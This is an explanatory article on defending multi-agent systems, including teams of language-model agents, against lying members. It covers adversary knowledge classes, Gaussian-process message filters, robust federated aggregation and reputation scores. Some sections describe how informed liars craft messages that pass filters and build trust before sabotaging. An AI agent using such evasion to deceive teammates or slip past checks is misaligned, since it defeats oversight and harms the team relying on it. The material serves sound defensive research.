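# Defending multi-agent communication against naive adversaries and against adversaries who know the defences

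## What does it mean for an adversary to know the defences?

A multi-agent system is a group of agents, such as robots, vehicles or computer programs, that each make their own decisions while working on a shared task. The agents usually exchange messages because each observes only part of the situation. An agent that sends false messages, whether because its hardware has failed or because somebody built it to deceive, can therefore ruin the decisions of all the others.

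Researchers who propose a defence usually report how much harm a lying agent did with it switched on. That figure means little unless they also state what the liar knew about the defence. A defence may stop a liar built without knowledge of it but fail against one built by somebody who has read its source code. Sometimes a designer can improve a defence against one kind of liar only by weakening it against the other.

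### A swarm with one liar

In a swarm of drones flying over terrain, each drone's camera might cover only a small patch of ground. No drone sees enough to tell what lies below, so each sends its neighbours a summary of its patch and combines their summaries with its own. Mitchell, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *Gaussian Process Based Message Filtering for Robust Multi-Agent Cooperation*, simulated a small version of this problem. They scattered six agents over a photograph of 32 by 32 pixels that showed either an aeroplane or a car. Each agent saw a window nine pixels on a side, about 8% of the picture, and had to decide which one the photograph showed.

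Every agent works in three steps. An encoder turns what the agent observes into a message, which is a list of numbers. An aggregation rule merges the agent's own observation with the messages it receives. A policy turns the merged result into a decision. With $o_i$ for the observation of agent $i$ and $N_i$ for its neighbours:

$$m_i = \mathrm{enc}(o_i), \qquad f_i = \mathrm{agg}(o_i, \{m_j : j \in N_i\}), \qquad \text{decision}_i = \mathrm{pol}(f_i)$$

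The sender is the agent that transmits a message, and the receiver is the agent that uses it. Every drone in the swarm is both. The encoder that produces the messages is learned in training, and people can't interpret the numbers it outputs. *CP-uniGuard* (Hu, Tao and colleagues, 2025) points out that this helps an attacker, because moderate changes to such encodings go unnoticed when cars share them.

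With six honest agents, the team in the miniature was right 75.0% of the time. This is its clean performance, meaning its accuracy with no adversary present. When Mitchell and colleagues replaced one agent with a liar, accuracy fell to 50.2%, about the same as guessing between the two kinds of picture.

One bad message in six can do this because the standard aggregation rule in such networks adds the messages up. The rule doesn't limit the size of any one message, so a sender that transmits large enough numbers in the wrong direction can outweigh five honest senders. A receiver that trusts every message doesn't check them against each other.

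Besides drones, the problem affects cars that share sensor data. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026), a survey of these systems, lists the features, object lists and position data that a malicious or faulty car could corrupt. Signing the messages does not prevent this, because a signature proves who sent a message but not whether it is true. The attacker in *From Per-Frame Search to Practical Attacks* (2026) can be an authenticated car with compromised software. False messages can also arise without an outside attacker. In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an earlier paper from Prorok's group, an agent trained only for its own reward learned to send false messages to teammates that kept sending true ones.

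The most important defence here is the message filter, which drops, repairs or down-weights suspicious messages before the receiver uses them. Mitchell and colleagues built one that compares neighbours' messages with one another and gives little weight to those inconsistent with the rest.

### Four classes of bad sender

Mitchell and colleagues test their filter on a hard version of the problem. The bad senders are "anonymous", so the filter can identify them only by their messages, and "unknown", so the designer cannot train the team against their behaviour in advance. The designer also does not know how much the bad senders know. To test a filter under this uncertainty about their knowledge, Mitchell and colleagues sort bad senders into four classes.

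| Class | Encoder and policy | Aggregation rule | Message filter | What it sends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | Makes no use of them | Makes no use of it | Makes no use of it | Wrong messages that serve no goal |
| Naive | Knows them | Knows its effect on ordinary messages | Unaware of any | The lies that work best on a team without a filter |
| Cautious | Knows them | Knows its effect on ordinary messages | Suspects one, has no details | Lies within the normal range of messages |
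| Fully informed | Knows them | Knows it completely | Knows it completely | Lies optimised against the filter itself |

(The authors' own name for the last class is "Omniscient".)

In these experiments, the liar is a small neural network that takes the honest message and outputs the message to transmit. Training adjusts it until its lies serve its goal, and it "knows" a defence only in the sense that its training process had access to that defence. A naive liar is trained against a team without the filter, and a fully informed one is trained with the filter running. A human attacker would know the defences in the everyday sense, but the effect on the messages is the same.

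A naive adversary does not know that the receiver filters messages. The filter is part of the aggregation rule, and a good filter hardly affects honest messages, so teams with and without one behave almost the same when every agent is honest. The naive adversary therefore has an accurate picture of the receiver until it starts lying.

A naive adversary is not necessarily weak. The naive adversary that reduced the team to coin-toss performance knew the encoder and the policy, and had been through the same kind of optimisation as the others. Mitchell and colleagues note that without a filter the naive and the fully informed adversary are the same agent, because there is nothing further to know. A faulty sender, by contrast, took the unfiltered team only from 75.0% to 74.2%. The effects of faulty and hostile senders differ so much that testing against one is little guide to the other. *Towards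 Safe World Models* (2026) makes it a rule for predictive models that evidence of robustness to random corruption does not count as evidence of robustness to an adaptive adversary.

A sender's class also depends on the filter it faces, so one sender can belong to two classes. Mitchell and colleagues compared their filter with a simpler one that checks only whether each message is plausible by itself. They trained a liar with full information about the simpler filter, and it learned to send messages that looked normal one at a time. They also used this liar, unchanged, as the cautious liar against their own filter, where making each message look normal is a sensible precaution but doesn't reflect full knowledge of the defence.

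### White-box, black-box and adaptive

Security research has older terms for how much an attacker knows. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attack as one where the attacker has full knowledge of the machine-learning system. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works, but may be able to query it and see the answers. Grey-box attacks cover everything in between.

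Authors disagree over whether "the system" includes the defence. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) defines a white-box attacker as one with complete access to the model and its defences. Hu and colleagues also call their attacker worst-case white-box, and they grant it the encoder, the aggregation rule, the decoder and all communication protocols, but they do not list the detector. Their formula for the attack maximises the receiver's error and has no term for escaping detection. Under the classification above, this attacker is naive, or at most cautious because a size limit keeps its changes small. A reader who saw only the label "white-box" would assume a much stronger attacker.

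Work on detecting doctored images treats the two questions separately. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) grades an attacker's knowledge of the victim model as white-, grey- or black-box, and its knowledge of the detector as zero, limited or perfect. Zero knowledge of the detector matches the naive adversary, and perfect knowledge matches the fully informed one, but limited knowledge matches none of the four classes. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) defines a limited-knowledge attacker as one that knows the detection scheme and lacks only the trained parameters, whereas a cautious adversary does not know even the scheme. This gap in the four classes matters because anyone who has read the paper behind a published filter is in roughly the limited-knowledge position.

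"Static" and "adaptive" describe attacks, while "naive" and "informed" describe attackers. A static attack is fixed in advance, without regard to the defence under test. An adaptive attack is designed or optimised against that particular defence. The naive liar's attack is heavily optimised but still static, because none of the optimisation involved the filter. Full information leads naturally to adaptive attacks, which is why NIST classes them as white-box, but an attacker can also adapt by trial and error without seeing the design. *Towards Safe World Models* classifies any study that tries one fixed perturbation on one fixed defence as non-adaptive, and holds that such a study cannot support a claim of robustness to an attacker who knows the defence or can iterate.

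### Knowledge and other resources

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes an attacker by its goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal determines how to measure the attack's effect. If the attacker wants a specific outcome, such as making a car fail to detect an object, the natural measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that succeed. If it wants to cause general harm, the drop in the team's performance is a better measure.

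An attacker's capabilities are how many agents it controls, how far it can alter a message, how much computing power it has and how many attempts it gets. They vary independently of its knowledge. The attacker in Hu and colleagues' work knows the whole perception model but can shift each number in its message by at most 0.1, while the naive liar in the drone miniature knows nothing of the filter and has no such limit. *From Per-Frame Search to Practical Attacks* holds capability fixed and varies knowledge. Its attacker controls one car and prepares offline on its own driving logs, in one case with a model from the same family as the victim's and in the other with no information about the victim's system. Mitchell and colleagues did the reverse in one test, keeping the liars cautious and increasing their number. In a team of eight whose filter allowed for one liar, adding a second lowered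 accuracy from 76.8% to 57.8%.

The number of attempts is a special case because each attempt can teach the attacker a little about how the defence responds. An attacker may even learn enough just by watching. Klonowski and Marciniak (2023), in *Preliminary Report*, consider an eavesdropper on a radio network who cannot read the messages but can use the pattern of transmissions to work out which algorithm the stations are running. They allow the eavesdropper's knowledge to be a probability distribution over candidate algorithms, which the eavesdropper refines by observing traffic. This is probably closer to a real attacker's situation than any of the four classes, which are best read as points on a scale.

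There is one kind of claim from which the attacker's knowledge disappears altogether. Carlini and colleagues write the worst-case loss of a model $f$ as

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x' :\, D(x,x') < \epsilon} L(f(x'), y)\right]$$

For each input $x$ with correct answer $y$, one finds the altered input $x'$ within distance $\epsilon$ of the original that produces the largest error $L$, then averages these errors over inputs. The distance $\epsilon$ limits the attacker's capability. The result does not depend on the attacker's knowledge, because the maximum is taken over every permitted alteration, including the one a perfectly informed attacker would choose. Similarly, a certified guarantee proves that performance stays above some bound for every attack within stated limits, whatever the attacker knows. The guarantee no longer applies if the attacker exceeds those limits, for instance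 by controlling more agents than the proof allows.

### Whom to design for

Most filters have no such proof, so their designers have to decide which adversaries to worry about. Mitchell and colleagues want countermeasures to work as well as possible against adversaries with low to medium knowledge (the naive and the cautious), "but only if this does not make the system much more vulnerable" to those with high knowledge (the informed). If $H(d,k)$ is the harm that an adversary with knowledge $k$ does to a team with defence $d$, the aim is to make $H(d,\text{naive})$ and $H(d,\text{cautious})$ small while keeping $H(d,\text{informed})$ below a ceiling.

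The authors do not say how high the ceiling is, or what "more vulnerable" compares with. If the comparison is with having no filter, the condition rules out only a backfire, where an adversary does more harm with the defence than without it. That condition is easy to meet in the drone miniature, where the team without a filter was already guessing. The condition is more demanding if it compares two filters, one of which gives up some protection against informed liars to gain more against naive ones.

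In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher system must not depend on secrecy and should be able to fall into enemy hands without trouble. Cryptographers still follow this rule, known as Kerckhoffs's principle, and assume that everything about a system except the key may be public. Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning and tell designers to assume that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. They permit small secrets if the defender can easily replace them and the attacker cannot extract them by querying the system. A receiver could therefore keep secret which random group of neighbours it will cross-check next, but it should assume the attacker knows that it cross-checks.

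Carlini and colleagues say there is "no justification" for studying attackers who are unaware of the defence. They consider stopping such attackers a bare minimum that does not show how a defence would fare against further attacks. A year later, however, Mitchell and colleagues put those attackers first.

The two groups disagree partly because they have different purposes. Carlini and colleagues want to know whether a claim of robustness is true, and they are surely right to test it against informed adversaries, since success against a naive adversary is very weak evidence of success against an informed one. They also accept that a defence's purpose should shape its evaluation, and that a spam detector whose attackers cannot access the underlying model needs a different test from a self-driving car. Mitchell and colleagues want to know which imperfect filter to install when nobody knows which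 kind of adversary it will face. A filter that stopped every informed adversary would also stop the naive ones, which would settle the choice. But when every available filter only reduces the harm, the one that works best against informed adversaries may not be the one that works best against naive ones, and a designer cannot work out from Kerckhoffs's principle alone how much protection against naive adversaries to give up for better protection against informed ones.

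## Why can a defence that stops naive senders fail against informed ones?

A naive adversary sends the lie that would do the most damage to a receiver who believes everything. That lie is usually extreme or odd, so a filter easily catches it. An informed adversary tells lies that each do less damage, so that the receiver keeps believing it. How much the filter still helps depends on how much less damage those lies do.

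### Maximum harm, subject to passing the filter

Let $h(m)$ be the harm that follows when the receiver uses message $m$. Let $M$ be the set of all messages a sender can transmit, and $P$ the part of $M$ that the filter lets through. The two adversaries then solve different problems:

$$\text{naive: } \max_{m \in M} h(m) \qquad\qquad \text{informed: } \max_{m \in P} h(m)$$

If the naive adversary's most harmful lie falls outside $P$, the filter drops it, and the team loses only what that sender would have contributed honestly. The informed adversary looks for the most harmful message inside $P$. Since $P$ is a subset of $M$, that message can't do more harm than the worst message in $M$, so a filter that only drops the liar's messages can't increase the worst-case harm. It eliminates the harm only if every message in $P$ is harmless.

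Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, wrote out this problem for federated learning, where many devices train one model together without pooling their data. Each device sends a version of the model, adjusted to its own data, to a server that merges them. The devices are the senders, the server is the receiver, and a "robust" merging rule does the work of a message filter. If the attacker controls the first $c$ of $m$ devices and the server uses rule $A$, the problem is

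$$\max_{w'_1,\dots,w'_c} s^{\top}(w - w'), \qquad w = A(w_1,\dots,w_m), \qquad w' = A(w'_1,\dots,w'_c,\,w_{c+1},\dots,w_m)$$

Here $w$ is the merged model when every device is honest, and $w'$ is the merged model after the lies. The vector $s$ records whether each parameter would have gone up or down in that round without the lies, and the attacker tries to push the model as far as possible the other way. The rule $A$ appears in the constraints, so an attacker who knows it can work out what a lie will achieve before sending it.

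In their main experiments, Fang and colleagues attacked three rules. Krum keeps the single version closest to its neighbours. For each parameter, trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest, while median takes the middle value. The table gives the error rates of a simple classifier of handwritten digits when 20 of 100 devices sent false versions.

| What the liars did | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median |
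|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no attack) | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Sent random messages | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Trained on flipped labels | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Tailored lies to the rule, seeing only their own data | 0.72 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Tailored lies to the rule, seeing everyone's data | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.29 |

Neither of the attacks that ignored the rule raised the error by more than 0.02. A designer who had tested only those two attacks would have thought all three rules safe. The harm also depended on knowing which rule was in use. In a separate test, lies tailored to trimmed mean left Krum's error at 0.14, while lies tailored to Krum raised it to 0.70.

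A sender that doesn't know the details of the defence can still solve a rough version of the problem. In *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2022) trained a lying agent to reduce its team's reward, but subtracted a penalty that grew with the squared distance between the lie and the honest message. This penalty makes the agent a cautious adversary. It stands in for the unknown set $P$, on the guess that a message close to an honest one will probably pass. Xue and colleagues expect a filter's effectiveness to "rapidly decrease" once the malicious agents know about it and adjust.

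### Why no cheap filter catches every liar

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem is general. A filter that barely hinders honest teams must let almost all honest messages through. A capable adversary can make its messages as similar to honest ones as it needs to, so the filter will let those through as well. Therefore, no such filter can reliably detect every adversary.

One can put a number on this. Compare everything the receiver sees when the sender is honest with everything it sees when the sender lies, and let $\mathrm{TV}$ be the largest difference in probability that the two cases give to any event (the "total variation distance"). If the filter rejects an honest sender with probability $\alpha$, then

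$$\Pr(\text{reject the liar}) \le \alpha + \mathrm{TV}$$

A filter that wrongly rejects 1% of honest messages can reject at most 6% of a liar's messages if their distribution stays within a total variation distance of 0.05 from that of honest messages.

The argument so far covers only detection, and an undetected liar may be harmless. Mitchell and colleagues point out in a footnote that an adversary which copies the honest message exactly is indistinguishable from a cooperative agent and does no damage. The remaining risk depends on what "similar to honest messages" means. If the lie must stay close to what this sender would truthfully have said at that moment, and the receiver's decision changes smoothly with the message, the harm shrinks as the lie gets closer to the truthful message. But the lie may only need to resemble something an honest agent could have said in other circumstances,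 in which case it can be completely false.

As an extreme case, suppose only one agent sees how a fair coin lands, and the receiver must act on its report. An honest agent reports heads half the time, and so does a liar who always reports the opposite of what it sees. The two look identical to the receiver, so $\mathrm{TV}$ is zero and any filter must treat them alike. But the receiver is wrong every time it trusts the liar. Even an elaborate filter can't prevent this except by ignoring the only agent who knows the answer.

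Most teams are less vulnerable than this because their members' observations overlap. If three drones can see the same stretch of road, a fourth can't convincingly describe a field there. The harm an informed liar can do undetected therefore depends largely on how much it alone sees. A filter that compares messages with one another can rule out more lies than one that checks each message separately, even when both hinder honest agents equally.

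For federated learning there is a proof along these lines. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, consider any method whose output depends on the contributions it receives and not on which of them come from honest devices. They say this covers every practical algorithm. For any such method there are cases in which the remaining error is at least of order

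$$\delta^2 \min\{A^2, \xi^2\}$$

where $\delta$ is the share of liars, $A$ (here a number, not the merging rule) limits how far a lie can stray from the honest average, and $\xi$ measures how much honest devices differ among themselves. The same set of contributions might have come from different groups of honest devices with different averages, and the method's one output cannot match them all. If honest devices all agreed, $\xi$ would be zero and so would the bound, since any liar would stand out.

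The error of a robust rule has a matching upper bound. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) defines such a rule as one whose expected squared error is at most proportional to the share of liars times the squared spread of the honest messages. The rule therefore keeps the harm within a known range but doesn't eliminate it.

A designer therefore has two options. The first is to accept more errors when there is no attack. In Fang and colleagues' experiments with a neural network on the same digits, the error rate without an attack was 0.04 for plain averaging, 0.06 for trimmed mean and median, and 0.11 for Krum. Trimming more values weakened their attack on trimmed mean but slightly raised the error rate without an attack, and they note that this may tempt the server's owner to trim less. The second option is to give the filter more evidence than one round of messages.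 Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking a sender's earlier messages, or whether its behaviour fits what it claims to see. In the coin example, a receiver who later learns how the coin fell can stop trusting the liar after a few tosses. Reputation systems work on this principle, but they also introduce a new danger.

### Less help, no help and backfire

The best possible lie does some amount of harm, $H_0$, to a team with no defence. If an informed adversary facing a defence does more harm than a naive one would but less than $H_0$, the defence helps less than it seemed to. If the harm equals $H_0$, the defence doesn't help. If it exceeds $H_0$, the defence makes the team worse off.

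To tell whether a defence has lost its protection or made things worse, an experimenter must also attack the undefended team, using lies designed for it. The table above has no column for plain averaging, so it shows that the three rules lost most of their protection but not whether they were worse than nothing. Fang and colleagues included plain averaging in a smaller experiment with 6,000 training images. Under attack by fully informed liars, the error was 0.69 with plain averaging, 0.89 with Krum, 0.32 with trimmed mean and 0.21 with median. Trimmed mean and median clearly still helped. The results suggest that Krum didn't help, but they don't establish that it made things worse, because plain averaging was attacked with lies designed for trimmed mean and so didn't face its own worst attack. Krum's error of 0.89 is also about what one gets by guessing among ten digits, and Fang and colleagues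 say that a single malicious device can make a plainly averaged model useless too.

*Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* (2025) reports that an attack built for trimmed mean raised the error to 0.13 with plain averaging, 0.42 with trimmed mean and 0.58 with median, from between 0.06 and 0.08 without an attack. Against this attacker, the team would have done much better with plain averaging, which is no defence at all. But Fang and colleagues found the reverse order for the same three rules, so the result depends heavily on the setting. Plain averaging was again not tested against an attack designed for it.

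If nothing limits the numbers a worker sends, even one worker can "arbitrarily distort the average" (*Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization*, 2026). The undefended harm $H_0$ is then unlimited, and no defence can make it worse. A defence can therefore increase the harm from the best possible attack only where something else already limits $H_0$, such as the physical range of a sensor or a crude check on message size.

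### Five agents and a reputation score

In this invented example, five agents each send a value to a receiver, which takes a weighted average. Four always send the correct value. The fifth lies, but a range check limits its error to at most 10. If its weight is $w$, the error in the average is at most $10w$.

| Scheme | Liar's weight | Error in the average |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, any liar | 0.20 | 2.0 |
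| Reputation scores, naive liar | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Reputation scores, informed liar | 0.50 | 5.0 |

The reputation scheme raises the weight of agents that have been right and lowers it for those that have been wrong, so a naive liar, which lies from the start, soon has almost no influence. An informed liar tells the truth until its weight reaches 0.5 and then lies. It does two and a half times the harm it could have done if the receiver had not kept scores.

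The weights add up to one, so any weight the scheme takes from one agent goes to the others. The scheme backfires once the liar's weight exceeds 0.2. Mitchell and colleagues' filter multiplies each message by a confidence between 0 and 1 and doesn't scale the others up to compensate, so no sender can end up with more weight than it had in the unfiltered team.

Krum is the opposite extreme, since it gives one sender all the weight. *A Little Is Enough* (2019) found that Krum could select a malicious version whose parameters each differed only slightly from the average, and discard everybody else's. The lies have to be small, but the extra weight can more than make up for that. If the receiver in the example used such a rule, and it let through errors of up to 3, the liar would cause an error of 3 instead of 2.

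Whether the reputation scheme is worth using also depends on whether the average error or the worst error matters more. The liar has to be honest, and therefore useful, while it builds up its reputation. If it lies in a share $f$ of all rounds, always at weight 0.5, the average error per round is $5f$, compared with 2 for a liar under equal weights who lies every time. The scheme does worse on average only if the liar can keep lying at that weight in more than 40% of rounds, and a scheme that reacts quickly will prevent that. For a team that averages temperatures all day, the scheme is probably still worth having. But if a single wrong answer can cause a collision or release a large payment, the worst round matters most, and the scheme raises the error in that round from 2 to 5.

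*DART* (2026), a reputation system for teams of language-model agents, faced three malicious agents that built up trust and then exploited it. One agent's reputation fell from 0.50 to 0.057 within two rounds, and the system removed that agent at round 32. The other two mixed honest work with their sabotage and lasted until rounds 41 and 50. The team's success rate dropped to 87.6% during the attack and returned to 99.8% once all three were gone. These figures compare the system only with itself before the attack, not with a team that keeps no scores, so we can't tell from them whether the trust it had granted made the attack worse.

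The timing of the checks matters too. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026), the owner of a system scores language-model agents on questions with known answers and tells the other agents how much to trust each one. One version sets the trust levels after ten warm-up questions and then freezes them, so it can't respond to an agent that is honest only during the warm-up. Another keeps updating trust on a random 20% of questions. A liar can't know which answers will count, and ten lies have a $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%, chance of all escaping a check. The paper reports that trust weights can be very effective, but a designer who expects informed liars should surely prefer the version that keeps checking.

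*An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh, 2025) describes the published system most like the invented one. Five language-model agents answer questions, and each has a credibility score that rises or falls with its contribution to good and bad answers. With three of the five agents instructed to mislead, the scores raised one team's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 65% to 75.5%. The agents never see their contribution scores, a precaution against "strategic gaming". The adversaries in the tests did not try to game the scores, and Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that more sophisticated ones might evade the scheme.

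Their results do show how misplaced trust can hurt a team. A second language model acts as judge and scores each agent's contribution. When they replaced it with a weaker model, the same team's accuracy fell by 54%. It is unclear whether that is a relative drop or one in percentage points, but either way accuracy was 35% or lower, compared with 65% when the team used no scores. The judge also grades the team's answers, so some of the fall may come from bad grading. The weaker judge's scores were wrong by accident, but an informed liar who makes them wrong on purpose harms the receiver in the same way.

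There are few clear published cases of that second kind. None of the measurements above compares a liar that builds up trust under a reputation scheme with the same liar in a team that weights all members equally. The example proves that a reputation scheme can backfire, but this evidence doesn't show how often real ones do.

### Honest agents shut out

A liar can also gain influence without improving its own standing if the defence excludes honest agents. Suppose the receiver in the five-agent example gives equal weight to every agent it hasn't excluded. Once it has wrongly excluded one honest agent, the liar's weight is a quarter and the error is 2.5. After two such exclusions the error is 3.3, and after three it is 5, the same as in the reputation case. The liar may cause these exclusions deliberately by making honest agents look unreliable, or the filter may exclude honest agents without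 the liar doing anything.

Fang and colleagues tested a similar case, in which the server checked each contribution on a small set of examples and threw out the 20 that seemed to damage accuracy most. With median as the merging rule, this extra step raised the error under one attack from 0.17 to 0.21 and under another from 0.19 to 0.25. They attributed the increase to the removal of honest contributions. The attackers had not designed their attacks against the extra step, so a defence can backfire even when nobody is trying to exploit it. With no attack the error stayed at 0.13, so a designer who tested only without attackers would have missed the problem. A variant that judged contributions by a finer measure of error lowered the error under the second attack from 0.19 to 0.13, but like the original step, it raised the error under the first.

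The danger is greatest when honest agents differ a lot, because an honest agent with an unusual view then looks like a liar. Peng and colleagues tested this with ten devices, one of which trained on wrongly labelled pictures. When every device held pictures of a different class, plain averaging beat all the robust rules they tried. When the devices held similar data, the simplest of their classifiers did noticeably worse with plain averaging than with the robust rules. The mislabelling device was a weak adversary, because wrong labels limit how harmful its contributions can be and it didn't adapt to the defence. The comparison also doesn't separate the harm that device did from what the robust rules lost by discarding unusual but honest contributions, though both hurt the team's performance.

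Permanent exclusion makes such mistakes permanent. *DynaTrust* (2026), a defence against agents that behave well for a long time and then turn malicious, criticises earlier methods for permanently blocking flagged agents. Letting agents regain trust helps honest ones that were falsely accused, but it also gives patient liars a second chance.

### Relying more on what got through

Finally, people who install a filter may let the receiver depend more on the remaining messages because they expect them to be cleaner. Suppose that without the filter, the receiver in the example took the midpoint between its own reading and the team's average, so a liar with a weight of 0.2 caused an error of 1. If the receiver drops its own reading because the messages are now "checked", an informed liar who passes the check causes an error of 2, even though the filter hasn't given the liar more weight within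 the team.

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026), a catalogue of threats to systems of language-model agents, describes several ways this can happen. In a chain of approvals, an agent may treat a confidence score from an earlier agent as independent confirmation, even though that earlier agent is the one it should be checking. A dishonest agent with a poor reputation may also plant false material that a well-regarded agent then repeats, lending it credibility. The catalogue presents these as possible failures and does not measure how often they occur.

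A designer can prevent this kind of failure by first setting how much the receiver relies on messages and then adding the filter. Mitchell and colleagues did this in their picture task. They trained the team to combine messages without a filter and only then switched it on, so the team had no chance to learn to trust filtered messages more.

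## How did one message filter fare against each kind of adversary?

Mitchell and colleagues' filter relies on the overlap between what nearby agents see. To use it, the receiver needs a prediction of how closely messages from two given positions should agree, and a rule for how much a disagreement counts against the sender.

### From messages to confidence weights

Mitchell and colleagues train the encoder together with a second network that learns to rebuild the picture from the encoder's numbers, which forces the encoder to keep as much of the picture as it can. A message contains the encoder's estimate of each number and a standard deviation that measures the estimate's uncertainty.

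The prediction comes from a Gaussian process, a statistical model of a quantity that varies with position. The model assumes that the values at any set of positions follow a joint normal distribution, in which the correlation between two values depends on their positions. A small neural network learns this correlation from honest observations, as a function of one agent's position relative to another's.

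The receiver then weighs three explanations for each message. The sender may be telling the truth, in which case its message should fit the others as the Gaussian process predicts. It may be telling a plausible lie, which describes a realistic scene unrelated to what its neighbours see. Or it may be telling an implausible lie, which fits no realistic scene. The filter models implausible lies by treating every possible message as equally likely.

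A hypothesis about the whole team, $h$, assigns one of these explanations to each member. Six agents allow 729 combinations, but only 13 if the designer assumes at most one liar: everybody is honest, or one of the six is telling one of the two kinds of lie. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each combination once the messages have arrived:

$$P(h \mid \text{messages}) = \frac{P(\text{messages} \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(\text{messages} \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

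The receiver can't compute $P(\text{messages} \mid h)$ exactly. It approximates the logarithm by measuring the mismatch (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the distribution that the messages describe and the one that $h$ predicts. The larger the mismatch, the less probable the hypothesis. The confidence of receiver $j$ in sender $i$ is then the total probability of all combinations in which $i$ is honest:

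$$c_j(i) = \sum_{h \,:\, i \text{ is honest in } h} P(h \mid \text{messages})$$

The receiver multiplies the sender's contribution by this number before adding it to the others.

In an invented example, each message is a single number. Suppose honest messages have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over all scenes, and two agents are close enough that their messages have a correlation of 0.9. The receiver's own reading is 1. If its neighbour is honest, the neighbour's message should be near 0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.44. If the neighbour is telling a plausible lie, the message could be any ordinary value. The receiver starts out 90% sure that the neighbour is honest and, for simplicity, ignores implausible lies.

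| Neighbour's message | Probability density if honest | Probability density if a plausible lie | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.27 | 97% |
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.40 | 71% |
| −0.25 | 0.03 | 0.39 | 40% |
| −1 | 0.00007 | 0.24 | 0.3% |

The message −1 is ordinary by itself, and only comparison with the receiver's own reading exposes it. A naive liar might well send it, whereas an informed liar would look for something like −0.25, which is badly wrong but which the filter still gives some weight.

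If the neighbour is so far away that the correlation is zero, an honest neighbour and a plausible liar are equally likely to send any given message. The receiver therefore stays 90% confident whatever ordinary value arrives. This means the filter cannot judge an agent that is the only one to see its part of the world.

The filter is not trained on examples of lying. Two settings control how sensitive it is to plausible and implausible lies, and Mitchell and colleagues chose them so that honest agents received an average confidence of 0.9.

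### Three filters on the picture task

The photographs of aeroplanes and cars in the picture task come from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. Mitchell and colleagues used 10,000 of them for training and 2,000 for testing. They also tested two filters simpler than the cross-check. A size threshold discards any message whose numbers are too large overall and fully accepts the rest. A single-message check uses the same kind of model as the cross-check but ignores the correlations between agents. They tuned both simpler filters to give honest agents about the same average weight as the cross-check.

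The table shows how often the honest agents identified the picture correctly. "Fully informed" means informed about the filter in that row.

| Filter | No liar | Faulty | Naive | Cautious | Fully informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 74.2% | 50.2% | 54.9% | – |
| Size threshold | 72.0% | 71.4% | 72.3% | 56.3% | – |
| Single-message check | 74.5% | 72.7% | 73.3% | – | 54.0% |
| Cross-check | 76.2% | 74.6% | 75.2% | 73.5% | 63.5% |

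With 2,000 test pictures, each figure is uncertain by roughly one percentage point, so small differences mean little. For instance, the cross-check probably doesn't improve an honest team, even though its clean performance is 1.2 points higher than the unfiltered team's. By another measure, it made the honest team 0.1% worse.

All three filters almost completely neutralised the naive liar. Even the size threshold, a very crude filter, raised accuracy from 50.2% to 72.3%. Testing against this liar alone would have given the researchers little reason to prefer the Gaussian process to the size threshold.

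Against the cautious liar, accuracy was 73.5% with the cross-check and 56.3% with the size threshold. The size threshold gave the liar's messages an average weight of 1.00, the same as with no filter. The single-message check has no separate entry for the cautious liar because making each message look normal is enough to evade that check, so the cautious and fully informed liars are the same in its case.

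The team scored 54.0%, not far above guessing, when it used the single-message check against liars trained with full information about that check. With the cross-check, it scored 63.5%. There is no corresponding figure for the size threshold, but a liar that knew the exact limit should do at least as well as the cautious one.

The faulty sender hardly affects the final accuracy, but the weights given to its messages show what each filter can detect. The cross-check gave them consistently low weights. The size threshold and the single-message check gave them average weights of 0.945 and 0.948, because a message about the wrong scene can look normal. The size threshold also increased the small harm the faulty sender did by 54%. That filter discards some honest messages, which would explain both this increase and the three-point drop in clean performance when it is used.

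### How much harm the filter removed

Accuracy counts only right and wrong answers. Mitchell and colleagues also measured the team's loss, which penalises confident wrong answers especially heavily. With no liar, the average loss was 0.508. The next table shows how much each liar added to it. The same four liars faced the team with the cross-check off and then on.

| Liar | Added loss, filter off | Added loss, filter on | Share removed |
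|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 0.024 | 0.016 | 33% |
| Naive | 2.934 | 0.009 | 99.7% |
| Cautious | 0.314 | 0.008 | 97.5% |
| Fully informed | 0.174 | 0.148 | 15% |

Switching the filter on removed only 15% of the harm done by the fully informed liar (last row), because the filter rarely recognised its messages. But making the messages hard to recognise had also made them less harmful. With the filter off, they added 0.174 to the loss, compared with 2.934 for the naive liar's. A liar facing an unfiltered team would send the naive liar's messages, so the filter lowered the harm from the best available attack from 2.934 to 0.148, or by 95%.

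Mitchell and colleagues argue that this second comparison is the right one. Since no cheap filter can detect every liar, they would judge a filter by the damage that the strongest attack able to get past it can still do. On that basis the worst increase in loss fell from 578% to 29%. (Their closing discussion gives 678% for the unfiltered team, but that is the total loss as a percentage of the baseline, not the increase.)

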